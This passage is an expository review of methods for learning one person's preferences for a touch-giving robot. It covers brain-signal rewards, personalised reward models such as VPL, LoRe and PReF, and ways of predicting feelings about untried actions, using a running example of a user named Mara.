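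Other projects use EEG to detect the *error-related potential*, the brain's response to seeing a mistake. In *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, Kim (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and carry it past obstacles. A neural network estimated the probability p that a person had perceived an error, and the arm received a reward of 1 − p combined with rewards for the task itself. The arm performed about as well as one trained with a detailed, hand-designed reward function, even though the network's estimates were only slightly better than chance for some people.

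However, the EEG recordings came from an existing dataset of 12 people who had watched a different robot. Nobody watched the simulated arm learn, so the experiment can't show whether those people would have liked the way it moved. The weight given to the brain signal may also matter. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) reports an average success rate of 0.22 without the signal, 0.37 at a weight of 0.3, and 0.14 at a weight of 0.5. Success varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.45 even for the best result, so the apparent advantage of 0.3 could be due to chance.

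Brain signals don't remove the need for a personal link either. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, measured blood flow at the front of the brain with near-infrared light while 25 people watched or controlled a robot arm and two video games. They trained models to tell good performance from bad using these measurements, and scored them by F1, which combines how many bad moments a model catches with how often its alarms are right:

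| Data used for training | F1 score |
|---|---|
| The same person only | 0.79 on average |
| A group that includes the person | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Other people only | 0.44 to 0.54 |
| Other people, plus about 20% of the person's data | 0.52 to 0.57 |
| Chance | 0.50 |

A model trained on other people's data performed roughly at chance. Adding a fifth of the new person's data raised the scores only slightly above chance, far below those of a model trained on that person alone. The best score may be somewhat inflated, because the models used overlapping stretches of the recording. If neighbouring stretches were split between the training and test data, the model was tested partly on data it had already seen.

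Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, then used recordings from 21 of these people to train a simulated robot arm. Adding the brain signal to the reward made little or no difference. The signal helped more when the researchers used it to adjust the *Q-value*, the robot's estimate of the total future reward it will get after an action. The improvement shrank when they corrupted the signal, which suggests the arm was learning from it.

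What it learned is less clear. Both projects labelled the data by how well the robot or game character was performing, and the researchers assumed that people's judgements would agree. That assumption is reasonable when a robot drops a block, but there is no objectively best way to greet Mara. A system trained on such labels would learn to recognise when she sees a mistake, which may have little to do with whether she wants a hug. The signal is also slow, since blood flow takes 5 to 7 seconds to respond, so a hug may be over before the system can detect her reaction.

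A reward based on a person's attention has a similar gap. Stolarz, Mitrevski and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based personalisation of robot behaviour for robot-assisted therapy*, trained a robot to choose the difficulty of a memory game and the feedback it gave, using the player's score and a camera-based estimate of their engagement. They also tried a version in which a supervisor could correct the robot's choices before it carried them out. In a test with six adults, the supervised version seemed to work best, although the researchers say they need a much larger study to confirm it. Supervision would be useful for a robot that touches people, because someone could stop a bad action before the user feels it, but the supervisor would have to know what the user would like.

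### Learning what a reaction means without labels

*Interaction-grounded learning* is a way to try to learn how reactions relate to reward without seeing the reward. Suppose the robot sometimes picks greetings at random and trains a model to guess, from Mara's reaction, which greeting it gave her. Her coughs won't help the model, because she coughs as often after a nod as after a hug. Her posture will help a lot if she leans back after hugs and forward after nods. The model therefore finds the parts of her reaction that depend on what the robot did, which are the parts that could reveal how she felt about it.

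The original method assumed that a reaction depends only on the hidden reward, so that two equally pleased people would react alike. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) lets the reaction also depend on the context, which can include who the person is. The paper proves that the system's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero as it gains experience. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) extends the method to tasks with several steps and a reward at the end, such as a conversation that leaves someone satisfied or not. The extended method recovered the true rewards accurately in experiments on artificial and real data. None of this work involved touch.

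The robot would still have to work out which reactions show pleasure. Mara's data would look the same whether leaning forward meant pleasure and leaning back displeasure, or the other way round. A designer can settle this by assuming, for example, that people dislike most actions chosen at random, so the rarer kind of reaction shows pleasure. This assumption may hold for news articles, since few of them interest any given reader. But with only three greetings, Mara may well like two of them, and the robot would then read her reactions backwards. It could avoid this by asking her once whether she had enjoyed the hug, as long as she didn't say yes just to be polite.

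## Personalised reward models that share data across people

If the robot asks Mara a question now and then, it may take months to collect fifty answers. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) say in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that a reward model usually needs thousands of comparisons. The robot's designers could make up the difference with other people's answers, but they would have to combine the data without losing the ways Mara's preferences differ from everyone else's.

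### When two people cancel out

Suppose Mara and her neighbour Tom each answer "hug or nod?" ten times. Mara always picks the nod and Tom always picks the hug. A pooled model has a single number, d, for how much more people value a hug than a nod, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of all twenty answers. The model picks the d that maximises the logarithm of that probability:

10 log σ(d) + 10 log σ(−d)

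σ is the logistic function. The maximum is at d = 0, so the model predicts that Mara and Tom will each pick the hug half the time, as if they were indifferent, even though both answered with perfect consistency. If the data contained three people like Tom for every one like Mara, d would be about 1.1, and a robot that picked the higher reward would hug everyone.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) reports both failures in simulations. When there was a majority preference, pooled models followed it. In a maze where simulated users wanted an agent to go to different places, the agent trained on the pooled reward ended up at a wrong goal.

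### A hidden variable for each person

Poddar and colleagues' own method, *variational preference learning* (VPL), gives the reward function a second input. The reward of an option s becomes r(s, z), where z is a short list of numbers that describes the person. Nobody observes z directly, so the system has to infer it from a few of the person's choices. Training repeats four steps:

1. *Pick a person* from the data, along with a few of their comparisons.
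2. *Encode the comparisons.* A neural network called the encoder turns them into a normal distribution over z. A wide distribution means that the comparisons leave a lot open.
3. *Draw a z* from this distribution and use r(s, z) to predict the person's choices.
4. *Adjust both networks* to increase the following quantity, averaged over people:

 E[log p(y | a, b, z)] − KL(q(z | D) ‖ p(z))

D is the set of comparisons that the encoder reads, and q(z | D) is the distribution it produces. The first term is the average log probability that the model assigns to the person's actual choice y between options a and b. It is high when z contains the information about this person needed to predict their choices. The second term penalises q(z | D) for differing from p(z), a fixed starting distribution that is the same for everyone. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the first distribution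 is from the second. Without the penalty, the encoder could give the people in the training data widely separated values of z, and a new person's z might fall in a gap between them, where the reward function has learned nothing.

Once the model is trained, adding a new person requires no further training. Mara answers a few questions, the encoder produces her distribution over z, and the robot scores greetings with r(s, z). In the simulations, active querying roughly halved the number of questions needed.

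Comparisons reveal little about the scale of someone's rewards, and Poddar and colleagues found that the scale varied widely between values of z. This made it hard to train one policy for everybody. They got better results by replacing an option's reward with the average probability that the person would prefer it to other options, which always lies between 0 and 1. The drawback for a robot that touches people is that a hug Mara finds unpleasant and one she finds unbearable could both score close to 0.

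#### How well VPL worked

Some of the simulated tasks involved household robots. In one, a robot had to put a bowl in whichever of five places the user preferred, and in another it had to tidy a kitchen by sorting objects according to either their function or their material. Robots that used VPL succeeded more often than those that used a pooled reward. Poddar and colleagues also tested the method on text, again with simulated users. These are the results for reward models based on GPT-2, a small language model:

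| Held-out comparisons | Pooled model | VPL |
|---|---|---|
| Four pets, all comparisons | 94.9% | 100% |
| Four pets, disputed comparisons only | 63.3% | 100% |
| Helpfulness or honesty, two types of user | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Four criteria, four types of user | 53.5% | 61.5% |

In the pet data, the two users agreed on the best and worst animals and disagreed only about the middle two. The pooled model did badly on that disagreement, even though it scored 94.9 percent overall. A robot could likewise score well by predicting that nobody wants to be slapped, even if it couldn't tell who wants a hug.

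The bottom two rows favour VPL for a different reason. Poddar and colleagues removed the comparisons on which all users agreed, so a pooled model was unlikely to do better than chance. They chose this design to test whether VPL could represent opposed tastes, and found that it could. VPL also stayed ahead of the pooled model when they reversed a quarter of the answers it received about a user. But the experiment doesn't show how often real people disagree so systematically. Poddar and colleagues say they had to invent users because no large, realistic dataset of diverse preferences existed.

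VPL may also make poor use of additional answers. In a test by Shenfeld and colleagues, simulated users preferred its personalised responses 80 percent of the time after both ten and twenty answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) also points to *posterior collapse*, a failure that Kim and Kim describe. When each person supplies little data, the encoder can learn to give almost everyone the same distribution over z, which turns VPL back into a pooled model.

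### Weighted sums of shared rewards

*Reward factorisation* describes a person more simply. It assumes that everyone's reward function is a weighted sum of the same few *base rewards*:

r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_Kφ_K(s)

Everyone shares the same base rewards φ, but each person has their own weights w. The designers learn both from many people's comparisons. For a new user, they keep the base rewards fixed and fit only the weights. A typical reward model represents a piece of text with 4,096 numbers, so a separate model for Mara would need 4,096 weights, while a model with eight shared base rewards needs only eight weights for her.

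In the earlier example of two types of people, type A valued a hug, a handshake and a nod at 2, 1 and 0, and type B valued them at −2, 0 and 1. A robot that had to choose one type could not describe someone who loved handshakes. If the robot instead uses the types as base rewards, with a weight of 6 on A and 4 on B, the hug gets 4, the handshake 6 and the nod 4, which describes that person well.

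LoRe (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) and PReF (Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) are methods of this kind. LoRe requires the weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1, while PReF allows any weights but penalises large ones.

#### Why the sign of a weight matters

With a single base reward and no negative weights, everyone whose weight isn't zero must rank the options in the same order. If the base reward favours hugs, the model can represent people who like hugs more or less strongly, but nobody who dislikes them. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, using artificial users who often had opposite preferences. With one base reward, LoRe predicted 50.9 percent of choices, about the same as guessing. Their own model, which allows negative weights, predicted 89.0 percent. LoRe reached 88.8 percent with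 a second base reward, because it could learn the reverse of the first.

More base rewards therefore help, but they may still not cover everyone's preferences. Suppose a man with arthritic hands likes nods best, hugs less and handshakes least. No combination of types A and B with positive weights produces that order. Weights of −10 and −6 do, giving the nod −6, the hug −8 and the handshake −10. LoRe could represent him only if it had learned another suitable base reward. Each extra base reward also adds a weight that the robot has to estimate from a new user's few answers.

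#### How PReF chooses its questions

PReF starts with a large table of people's choices, with a row for each person and a column for each pair of options. It uses *singular value decomposition*, a standard way to find the main patterns in a table, to get a first guess at the base rewards and weights. Training then adjusts both to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

To learn a new person's weights, PReF picks the question with the highest score on

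√(φᵀ H⁻¹ φ), where H = βI + Σ p(1 − p) φₛφₛᵀ

In this formula, φ lists the differences between the two options on each base reward. The sum runs over the questions the person has already answered, p is the estimated probability that they would pick the first option in each, and β is the strength of the penalty on large weights. H measures how much the answers have revealed about each weight. Dividing by H favours questions about weights that are still uncertain.

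Suppose there are two base rewards, β is 1, and Mara has answered four questions whose options differed by 1 on the first base reward and not at all on the second. If she was equally likely to choose either option each time, each answer added 0.25 to the first entry of H, which is now 2. Another question like these scores √(1/2), or 0.71, while one whose options differ by 1 on only the second base reward scores 1, so PReF asks the second kind of question.

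If the robot expects Mara to refuse a hug 88 percent of the time, her refusal adds only about 0.11 to H. Under this rule, the robot would remain unsure how strongly she dislikes hugs, so it would go on asking about them more than twice as often as about something she was equally likely to accept or refuse. That is harmless if it only asks in words, but it shouldn't be allowed to find out by hugging her.

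PReF needed 10 to 20 questions to estimate a user's weights. With 15 chosen questions, it did as well as with more than 40 random ones. Shenfeld and colleagues then tested it on 28 volunteers, who each chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. PReF learned from the first 15 choices. In the other 15, one answer was OpenAI's GPT-4o default and the other was a version adapted to the volunteer, who didn't know about the switch. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 57.4 to 76.6 percent).

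PReF achieved this real improvement over a good default with base rewards learned entirely from simulated users. However, its win rate with simulated people had been 83 percent after ten answers, so the simulations probably overstated how well the method works. The experiment also didn't compare each volunteer's version with one adapted to a different volunteer. If the adaptation made answers clearer or more detailed in a way that nearly everyone liked, the volunteers would have preferred it even if PReF had learned nothing specific to them.

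### What happened without the personal terms

Eldagla and colleagues made that kind of comparison on two datasets of real people's choices between chatbot answers. PRISM has about 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and Community Alignment has 15,000 from five countries. Both record who made each choice.

Their method, *Reward Basis Decomposition*, splits each person's weights into a part w̄ that everyone shares and a personal deviation δ:

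r(s) = e(s)ᵀ V (w̄ + δ)

e(s) is the language model's numerical representation of an answer, and V converts it into base rewards. After fitting the model, Eldagla and colleagues set everyone's δ to zero. If the personal terms had captured real differences between people, the predictions should have become worse.

Among 200 Community Alignment users with a median of 225 comparisons each, removing the personal terms from the model changed held-out accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19. The whole improvement of about 3 points over the pretrained reward model, which scored 64.0 percent, came from the part of the model shared across users.

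Training penalises large personal deviations, but removing this penalty did not change the null result, and neither did looking only at people with at least 200 comparisons. On both datasets, somebody else's weights predicted a person's choices about as well as their own weights did, so the weights probably do not describe individual taste.

#### Preferences planted on purpose

Eldagla and colleagues' method might have found no differences between real people because it couldn't detect them, so they tested it on 60 artificial users with known preferences. At least two users disagreed about which answer was better in 37 percent of the distinct pairs. A single shared reward predicted 52.2 percent of choices, while each user's own weights predicted 91.1 percent. Averaged over four runs, a user's own weights predicted their choices better than another user's weights did by 40 percentage points,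 compared with about zero for the real people.

They also altered the numerical representations of real PRISM answers so that two groups of users had exactly opposite preferences. Accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent, with only 15 comparisons per user. So the method could find a strong, simple disagreement even with as little data as PRISM has.

Eldagla and colleagues say that their controls do not rule out preferences that are weaker or take a different form. PRISM has about a tenth as much data per person as Community Alignment, and the planted preference was half as large as the typical difference between two answers. Someone might want short answers about recipes and long ones about medicine, for instance, which a fixed set of weights could miss. The study tested only one pretrained reward model, and even among the artificial users, its method matched only about half to their own preferences.

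#### The error in LoRe's data

The null result contradicts Bose and colleagues' original paper, which reported 71.0 percent accuracy on PRISM against 62.5 percent for a pooled model, with about four comparisons per person. Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's released code stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list. This added brackets and quotation marks to the rejected answers, so a model could identify the chosen answer by punctuation without learning anything about the user.

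When Eldagla and colleagues corrected this error, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98 percent to about 59 percent, no better than the pretrained reward model. They report, citing private correspondence with LoRe's developers, that the error had affected the published numbers. The error may not fully explain LoRe's published advantage, since a pooled model could also have learned to spot the brackets, yet the original paper had the pooled model 8.5 points behind. Even so, the 71 percent figure is unreliable.

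LoRe's results on PersonalLLM, a synthetic dataset, are also weaker evidence than they seem. LoRe scored 93.8 percent and a pooled model scored 86.4 percent, but the dataset's users were weighted sums of ten reward models, with positive weights that added up to 1, which is exactly how LoRe models people.

### Other tests from 2026

Two newer methods did somewhat better on real people's choices. The table shows the accuracy of predictions for people whose data the developers did not use to train the shared part of the model:

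| Data | Pooled model | LoRe | VPL | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 60.2% | 59.7% | 58.8% | 61.6% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 65.2% | 67.7% | 57.0% | 70.3% |
| Chatbot Arena | 78.1% | 78.4% | 61.9% | 81.0% |

The PRISM row comes from Lee and colleagues, who found that neither LoRe nor VPL beat a pooled model on this dataset. Their own method, Variational Reward Factorization, gained 1.4 points. It represents both the person and the base rewards as probability distributions, and gives uncertain estimates less influence during training. When they kept the personal weights but replaced the method's loss function with the ordinary one, accuracy on PRISM fell below the pooled model's.

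The other rows come from *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which adds unjudged answers to the training data. The model predicts whether each user would like each answer, and the method trains on its high-confidence predictions as if they were real judgements. This requires scores that are comparable between questions, so the method pushes the average score of each pair towards zero. Scores of 101 and 100 for one pair, and 1 and 0 for another, would ideally both become 0.5 and −0.5. Centring each pair on zero is only a convention. If Mara disliked both options in a pair, the one she disliked less would still get a positive score.

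PerSPL had extra data that the pooled model lacked, so comparing LoRe with the pooled model is fairer. LoRe scored 2.5 points higher on the Reddit summaries and 0.3 points higher on Chatbot Arena. The Reddit result is the best evidence here that personal weights can help with real people. But on that data the pooled model barely outperformed the reward model it started from, which scored 64.6 percent, and the pooled model's results varied by about 3 points between runs. Training the pooled model better might close part of the gap. VPL's low scores are also hard to interpret, because Xu and colleagues ran it on a much older language model than they used for most of the other methods.

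*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from pairs of answers that are meant to differ mainly in how well they suit the preferences of the person asking. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with a list of what the person who asked it wanted from an answer. A language model wrote one answer that met these wishes and another that avoided them. Human annotators rated both kinds of answer highly for general quality, but on the personal wishes they gave the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

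The best reward model picked the right answer at most 75.94 percent of the time in any subject area. It had no information about the user, so much of what people wanted must have been what most people want. The annotators also rated the rejected answers slightly lower for general quality, which may have helped the models choose. VPL scored between 58 and 67 percent, and a pooled model trained on the same data scored between 58 and 61 percent. This was a poor test of VPL's main idea, though, because VPL is supposed to infer someone's taste from several answers and the dataset has only one question per user. The users also didn't choose between the answers themselves.

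These results suggest that adding personal weights to a well-trained shared model will improve predictions on ordinary chatbot data by a few percentage points at best. The simulations show that the same methods can do far better when people have strong and opposite tastes.

### Starting with someone new

The robot has to assume something about Mara before she has answered anything. Reward Basis Decomposition starts at δ = 0, so it treats her as an average person. PReF pulls her weights towards zero, so it scores all greetings equally until she answers. Starting from the average person is better when the average is informative, as it was on Community Alignment, but riskier when a mistake would be much worse for some people than for others.

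The penalty on δ then determines how quickly her own answers take over. Suppose people on average value a hug at 1 more than a nod, and the robot estimates Mara's deviation δ by minimising

n log(1 + exp(1 + δ)) + δ²/2

after she has chosen a nod over a hug n times in a row. The first term falls as the model gets better at predicting her refusals, and the second rises as she moves away from the average. At first, the robot gives her a 73 percent chance of choosing a hug. After one refusal this drops to 60 percent, after three to 43 percent and after ten to 22 percent. A smaller penalty would make it learn faster, but also overreact to a nod she chose because she was carrying shopping.

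On real data, early answers can do more harm than good. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the shared part of their model on 140 Community Alignment users, then adapted it to 60 others:

| Comparisons from the new user | Shared weights only | With personal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The differences are small and partly noise, but adaptation never helped. A designer could therefore keep the shared prediction until the personal one proves more accurate on some of Mara's answers set aside for testing.

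Lee and colleagues try to measure how uncertain the robot should be about a new user. Their encoder turns each answer into a normal distribution with variance σᵢ² and combines these distributions using the rule 1/σ² = Σ 1/σᵢ², so two answers with a variance of 1 each give a combined variance of 0.5. This helped make the method's probabilities more realistic. On PRISM, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for a pooled model. That improvement could be more useful to a robot than a small gain in accuracy, because the robot needs to detect when its predictions are guesses.

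But the combined variance doesn't depend on whether the answers agree. If Mara loves hugs on Monday and refuses them on Tuesday, the rule still makes the robot's estimate of her preference more certain, and that estimate may be a mild liking that she never has. A system for touch would have to treat such contradictions as evidence that her wishes vary.

### What a test on touch would need

All of these tests with real people used text. VPL's robot tasks were simulated and didn't involve touching a person. Personal weights might matter more for touch than for chatbot answers, because nearly everyone wants an answer to be correct and clear, while people can want opposite things from the same touch. In Schirmer and colleagues' experiment with a robot-held brush, about half of the participants preferred slow strokes and half preferred fast ones. This split looks more like the preferences Eldagla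 and colleagues planted than like those in PRISM. A single base reward for speed, with positive weights for some people and negative weights for others, might capture much of the difference, but nobody in these studies has tried it.

To find out, researchers would need to give many people the same touches, because PReF learns its base rewards from people who have judged the same pairs. PRISM's participants had each judged different pairs, so Shenfeld and colleagues had to fill in the table with simulated judgements. With touch, researchers could collect real judgements, because a machine can repeat a stroke or a squeeze exactly. As with the greetings, the options should include no touch at all.

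Participants would also have to come back on another day. The researchers could then measure how closely people's answers matched their earlier ones, which would show how accurate any model could be, and test each model on a day it hadn't learned from. They would need to vary the order of the touches, because people's enjoyment changes within minutes.

The most important comparison is between predictions made with the shared weights, the person's own weights and a stranger's weights. If a stranger's weights predict a person's answers as well as their own do, the model hasn't learned anything personal. With 100 people and 20 test comparisons each, the standard error of an accuracy figure would be about 1.1 percentage points if the answers were independent. That is precise enough to detect an improvement of 5 points, but probably not the 1 or 2 points that Lee and colleagues found on PRISM.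 If each person also answered 15 comparisons to train the model, they would feel 70 touches in all, so the sessions would have to be short and easy to stop.

A model could still become more accurate overall without making fewer of the errors that matter most. It might get better at predicting which of two pleasant strokes someone prefers, but continue to recommend hugs for people who can't bear them. The researchers should therefore report separately how often each model predicts that a touch will be welcome when the person finds it unpleasant.

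## Predicting how a person would experience an untried action

Suppose the robot has lived with Mara for a month. It has shaken her hand dozens of times and knows how firm a grip she likes. But it has never hugged her, so its designers need another way to estimate how a hug would feel to her. They could imagine being her, find people who have already had the hug, work out her feelings from what she wants and expects, or have a language model play her part.

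### Imagining her view and asking for it

*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether imagining another person's perspective helps people understand that person. Beforehand, 68 percent of 336 people given descriptions of such tests predicted that it would improve accuracy. In the first 15 experiments, people judged strangers' emotions from faces, eyes or postures, or tried to spot fake smiles and lies. Those told to imagine being the other person did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than those given no instructions. In the next nine, most people predicted the tastes and opinions of a partner or a stranger. Imagining didn't help there either, and on one of three measures it made the predictions slightly worse. People relied less on their own views when they imagined someone else's, but what they used instead was no more accurate.

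The last experiment also tested asking the partner directly. One member of each of 104 couples predicted, on a seven-point scale, how strongly their partner would agree with 20 statements. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

| What the predictor did | Average error | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they got right |
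|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements | 1.15–1.21 | 6.4–7.4 | 13.5–14.5 |
| Asked about all of them | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Everyone was far too confident, and their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy. So if Mara's sister is sure that Mara would love a hug from the robot, her certainty is poor evidence that Mara would. The same is true of a designer's certainty, even if the designer has tried hard to picture the scene.

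Asking improved predictions only for the statements that the couples had discussed, which is unsurprising because the researchers had chosen statements on unrelated subjects. Likes and dislikes about touch are probably more closely related, since people who enjoy one speed of stroking tend to enjoy the others. Still, the robot may not learn much about hugs from Mara's answers about handshakes, so it would do better to ask her about hugs.

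The partners in this experiment reported opinions they already held. Mara can do the same if the robot asks whether she likes hugs from her sister, because she can answer from memory. But if she has never hugged a robot, she has to predict her own feelings to say whether she would like a hug from one.

### Asking someone who has tried it

People are bad at predicting how they will feel. Time magazine describes earlier research which found that people overestimate how unhappy they will be after a bad test result, a disability or a missed promotion, and how happy they will be after winning a prize or taking revenge.

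In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert and colleagues (2009) asked undergraduates to predict how they would feel about a five-minute speed date (25 people) or an evaluation by their peers (88 people). Those who knew only how another undergraduate had reacted to the event made more accurate predictions than those who had information about the event itself. Both the participants and independent judges had believed the opposite.

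A robot could use the same method by collecting reports from people it has already hugged. Suppose people's ratings of the hug have variance V. If the robot always predicts the average rating, its mean squared error is V. Using one randomly chosen person's rating instead doubles the error to 2V, because that person also differs from the average. Averaging ten people's ratings reduces it to 1.1V. One person's report predicts Mara's rating better than the population average does only if that person is similar enough to Mara that their ratings correlate at more than 0.5.

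One report could therefore be such an improvement only if the students' own forecasts were poor or the students reacted much alike. It is plausible that they reacted alike, because they were all at Harvard, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Psych Study Investigates Predictors of Happiness*. A report from a healthy 20-year-old may be much less useful to a woman in her eighties with sore shoulders.

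Other people's reports are least reliable when people's reactions differ most. Suppose eight people in ten would rate the robot's hug 8 out of 10 and the other two would rate it 2. If Mara is one of the two, a random person's report will mislead the robot 80 percent of the time, and averaging many reports would give about 6.8, still far from her rating of 2. Choosing people who resemble her could help. *Persona-E$^2$* (2026), a dataset of readers' emotional responses to events, reports that readers with similar personalities agreed more with each other than with other readers. But those readers were responding to text, and it isn't known which similarities matter for a hug.

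Volunteers also have to try a new gesture before anyone can report how it feels, and they may be more receptive to it than most people. HuggieBot's volunteers, for example, were unusually fond of hugs.

### Working out the feeling from its causes

According to *appraisal theory*, an emotion depends on how a person evaluates an event: whether she wanted it, whether she expected it, who caused it and with what intention. If the robot knew Mara's desires and expectations, it could in principle calculate her reaction to an action nobody had tried.

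*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) presents a detailed model of this kind for a game from a British television show. Two players secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they get half each. If both steal, they get nothing, and if only one steals, that player takes everything. The model predicts how strongly a player will feel each of 20 emotions when the choices are revealed.

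1. *Describe how a player chooses.* The expected value of a choice a is

 E[U(a)] = Σ P(b) × [w₁ν(money − hoped-for money) − w₂ν(lead) − w₃ν(deficit)]

The sum runs over the opponent's possible choices b, and P(b) is how likely the player thinks each one is. "Lead" is how much more the player gets than the opponent, and "deficit" is how much less. The weights w represent how much the player cares about each, and ν is a logarithmic function that makes an extra $1,000 matter less in a large pot. Further terms cover what the player wants the audience to think of them. A softmax formula turns the expected values into probabilities of splitting and stealing.
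2. *Work backwards from the choice.* In this step, called *inverse planning*, the model uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of wishes and beliefs that would have made the player's choice likely. Someone who split probably expected the opponent to split too, and probably disliked the idea of taking everything.
3. *Compute the appraisals.* Given those wishes and beliefs, the model calculates how good the outcome was for the player and how much better or worse it was than the player expected. It also calculates how much better or worse things would have been if the player, or the opponent, had chosen differently.
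4. *Turn appraisals into emotions.* The model learned the links from 554 people's predictions of players' emotions. For example, a player feels more gratitude when the opponent could have taken the money but didn't.

The researchers tested the model on new predictions by 1,512 people about 20 invented players, each with a photograph and a short description such as "Software engineer at Google". They measured agreement with a concordance coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of numbers are identical. They also tested a version of the model that learned nothing from the player's choice and another in which players cared only about money.

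| Version | Agreement on all emotions | Agreement on how a player differs from a generic one |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.854 | 0.439 |
| Nothing learned from the choice | 0.762 | 0.089 |
| Money only | 0.663 | 0.116 |

As with the pet comparisons, a model can score well overall and still fail to tell people apart. The version in the middle row predicted the emotions nearly as well as the full model because most of the variation came from the outcome of the game, but it could predict almost nothing about how one player would differ from another.

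#### An unexpected hug

A simplified version of the scheme would work as follows for Mara. The robot rolls towards her and she holds out her hand. Suppose 80 percent of people who value their distance would hold out a hand, but only 30 percent of those who want closeness would. If the robot began with even odds, it now assigns a 73 percent probability to her valuing her distance. It also assumes she was 90 percent sure of getting a handshake.

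Then it hugs her.

| | Mara values distance | Mara values closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the handshake she expected | 1 | 1 |
| Value of the hug | −3 | 3 |
| Average value she expected | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Hug compared with her expectation | −3.6 | +1.8 |
| Hug compared with a handshake | −4 | +2 |

The left-hand column describes an unpleasant surprise that the robot could have avoided, which is likely to annoy Mara. If she thinks that stepping back would have prevented the hug, she may also feel some regret. The right-hand column describes a pleasant surprise. The robot should predict a 73 percent chance of the first reaction and a 27 percent chance of the second, not a mild reaction in between.

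The reason for the hug matters too. If Mara had stumbled and the robot had caught her in the same embrace, the alternative would have been a fall. If that fall is valued at −10, being held is 7 points better, so the scheme predicts relief.

But the −3 and the 3 are what make the calculation personal, and someone has to supply them. Houlihan and colleagues gave their model other people's ratings of what each player cared about. The robot would have to learn Mara's values from her behaviour or her answers, which is the original problem. Appraisal also leaves out much of what makes touch pleasant or unpleasant. A hug can be welcome, expected and well meant, and still hurt her shoulder. Houlihan and colleagues also note that the important features of most social situations are harder to specify than those of a game with two choices and a pot of money.

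#### Do observers know what people feel?

Houlihan and colleagues modelled how observers predict players' emotions, but state that they didn't test whether the predictions were right. Their data don't include the players' actual feelings. This is typical of the research on how people reason about emotions that Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018) review in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*.

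There is some evidence that appraisals also predict what people say they feel. Houlihan and colleagues cite a project in which a classifier received people's ratings of 25 appraisals for 6,000 real events and picked the self-reported emotion from 14 options 51 percent of the time. The classifier did much better than guessing, but people had already done the difficult part by rating the appraisals.

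A model that matched observers' judgements perfectly could still be wrong about what the person feels. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) tested whether audio and language models that predict observers' judgements could also predict speakers' own reports. Concordance with those reports was about 0.3 for valence and about zero for arousal. For valence, it rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when the topic was personally significant to the speaker. The robot might therefore do better on the events Mara cares about most, although the study involved people speaking rather than being touched.

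### Simulating Mara with a language model

Language models are trained on many descriptions of how people react to things, and they can also process what a person has said about herself. The designers could interview Mara, give the transcript to a model and use the model to predict how she would feel about a hug. Researchers call such a simulation a *digital twin*.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, did this for 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. They also completed surveys and played economic games for real money, then repeated the measures two weeks later. The current version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, to simulate them. These are its results on 150 questions from the General Social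 Survey, a long-running American survey:

| Prediction | Same answer as the person |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Age, sex, race and similar facts improved accuracy by only about one percentage point over guessing the most common answer. The interview improved it by ten, which is good evidence that a language model can learn something about an individual from what she says. Much of the interview was unnecessary, since accuracy fell only to 67.1 percent when the researchers deleted a random 80 percent of the transcript.

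The researchers removed questions that overlapped with the interview. Even so, the interviews contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and enough information to infer the answers to about four in ten. For instance, someone who describes being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. If an interview didn't cover physical contact, the model would presumably have much less information about how the person feels about hugs.

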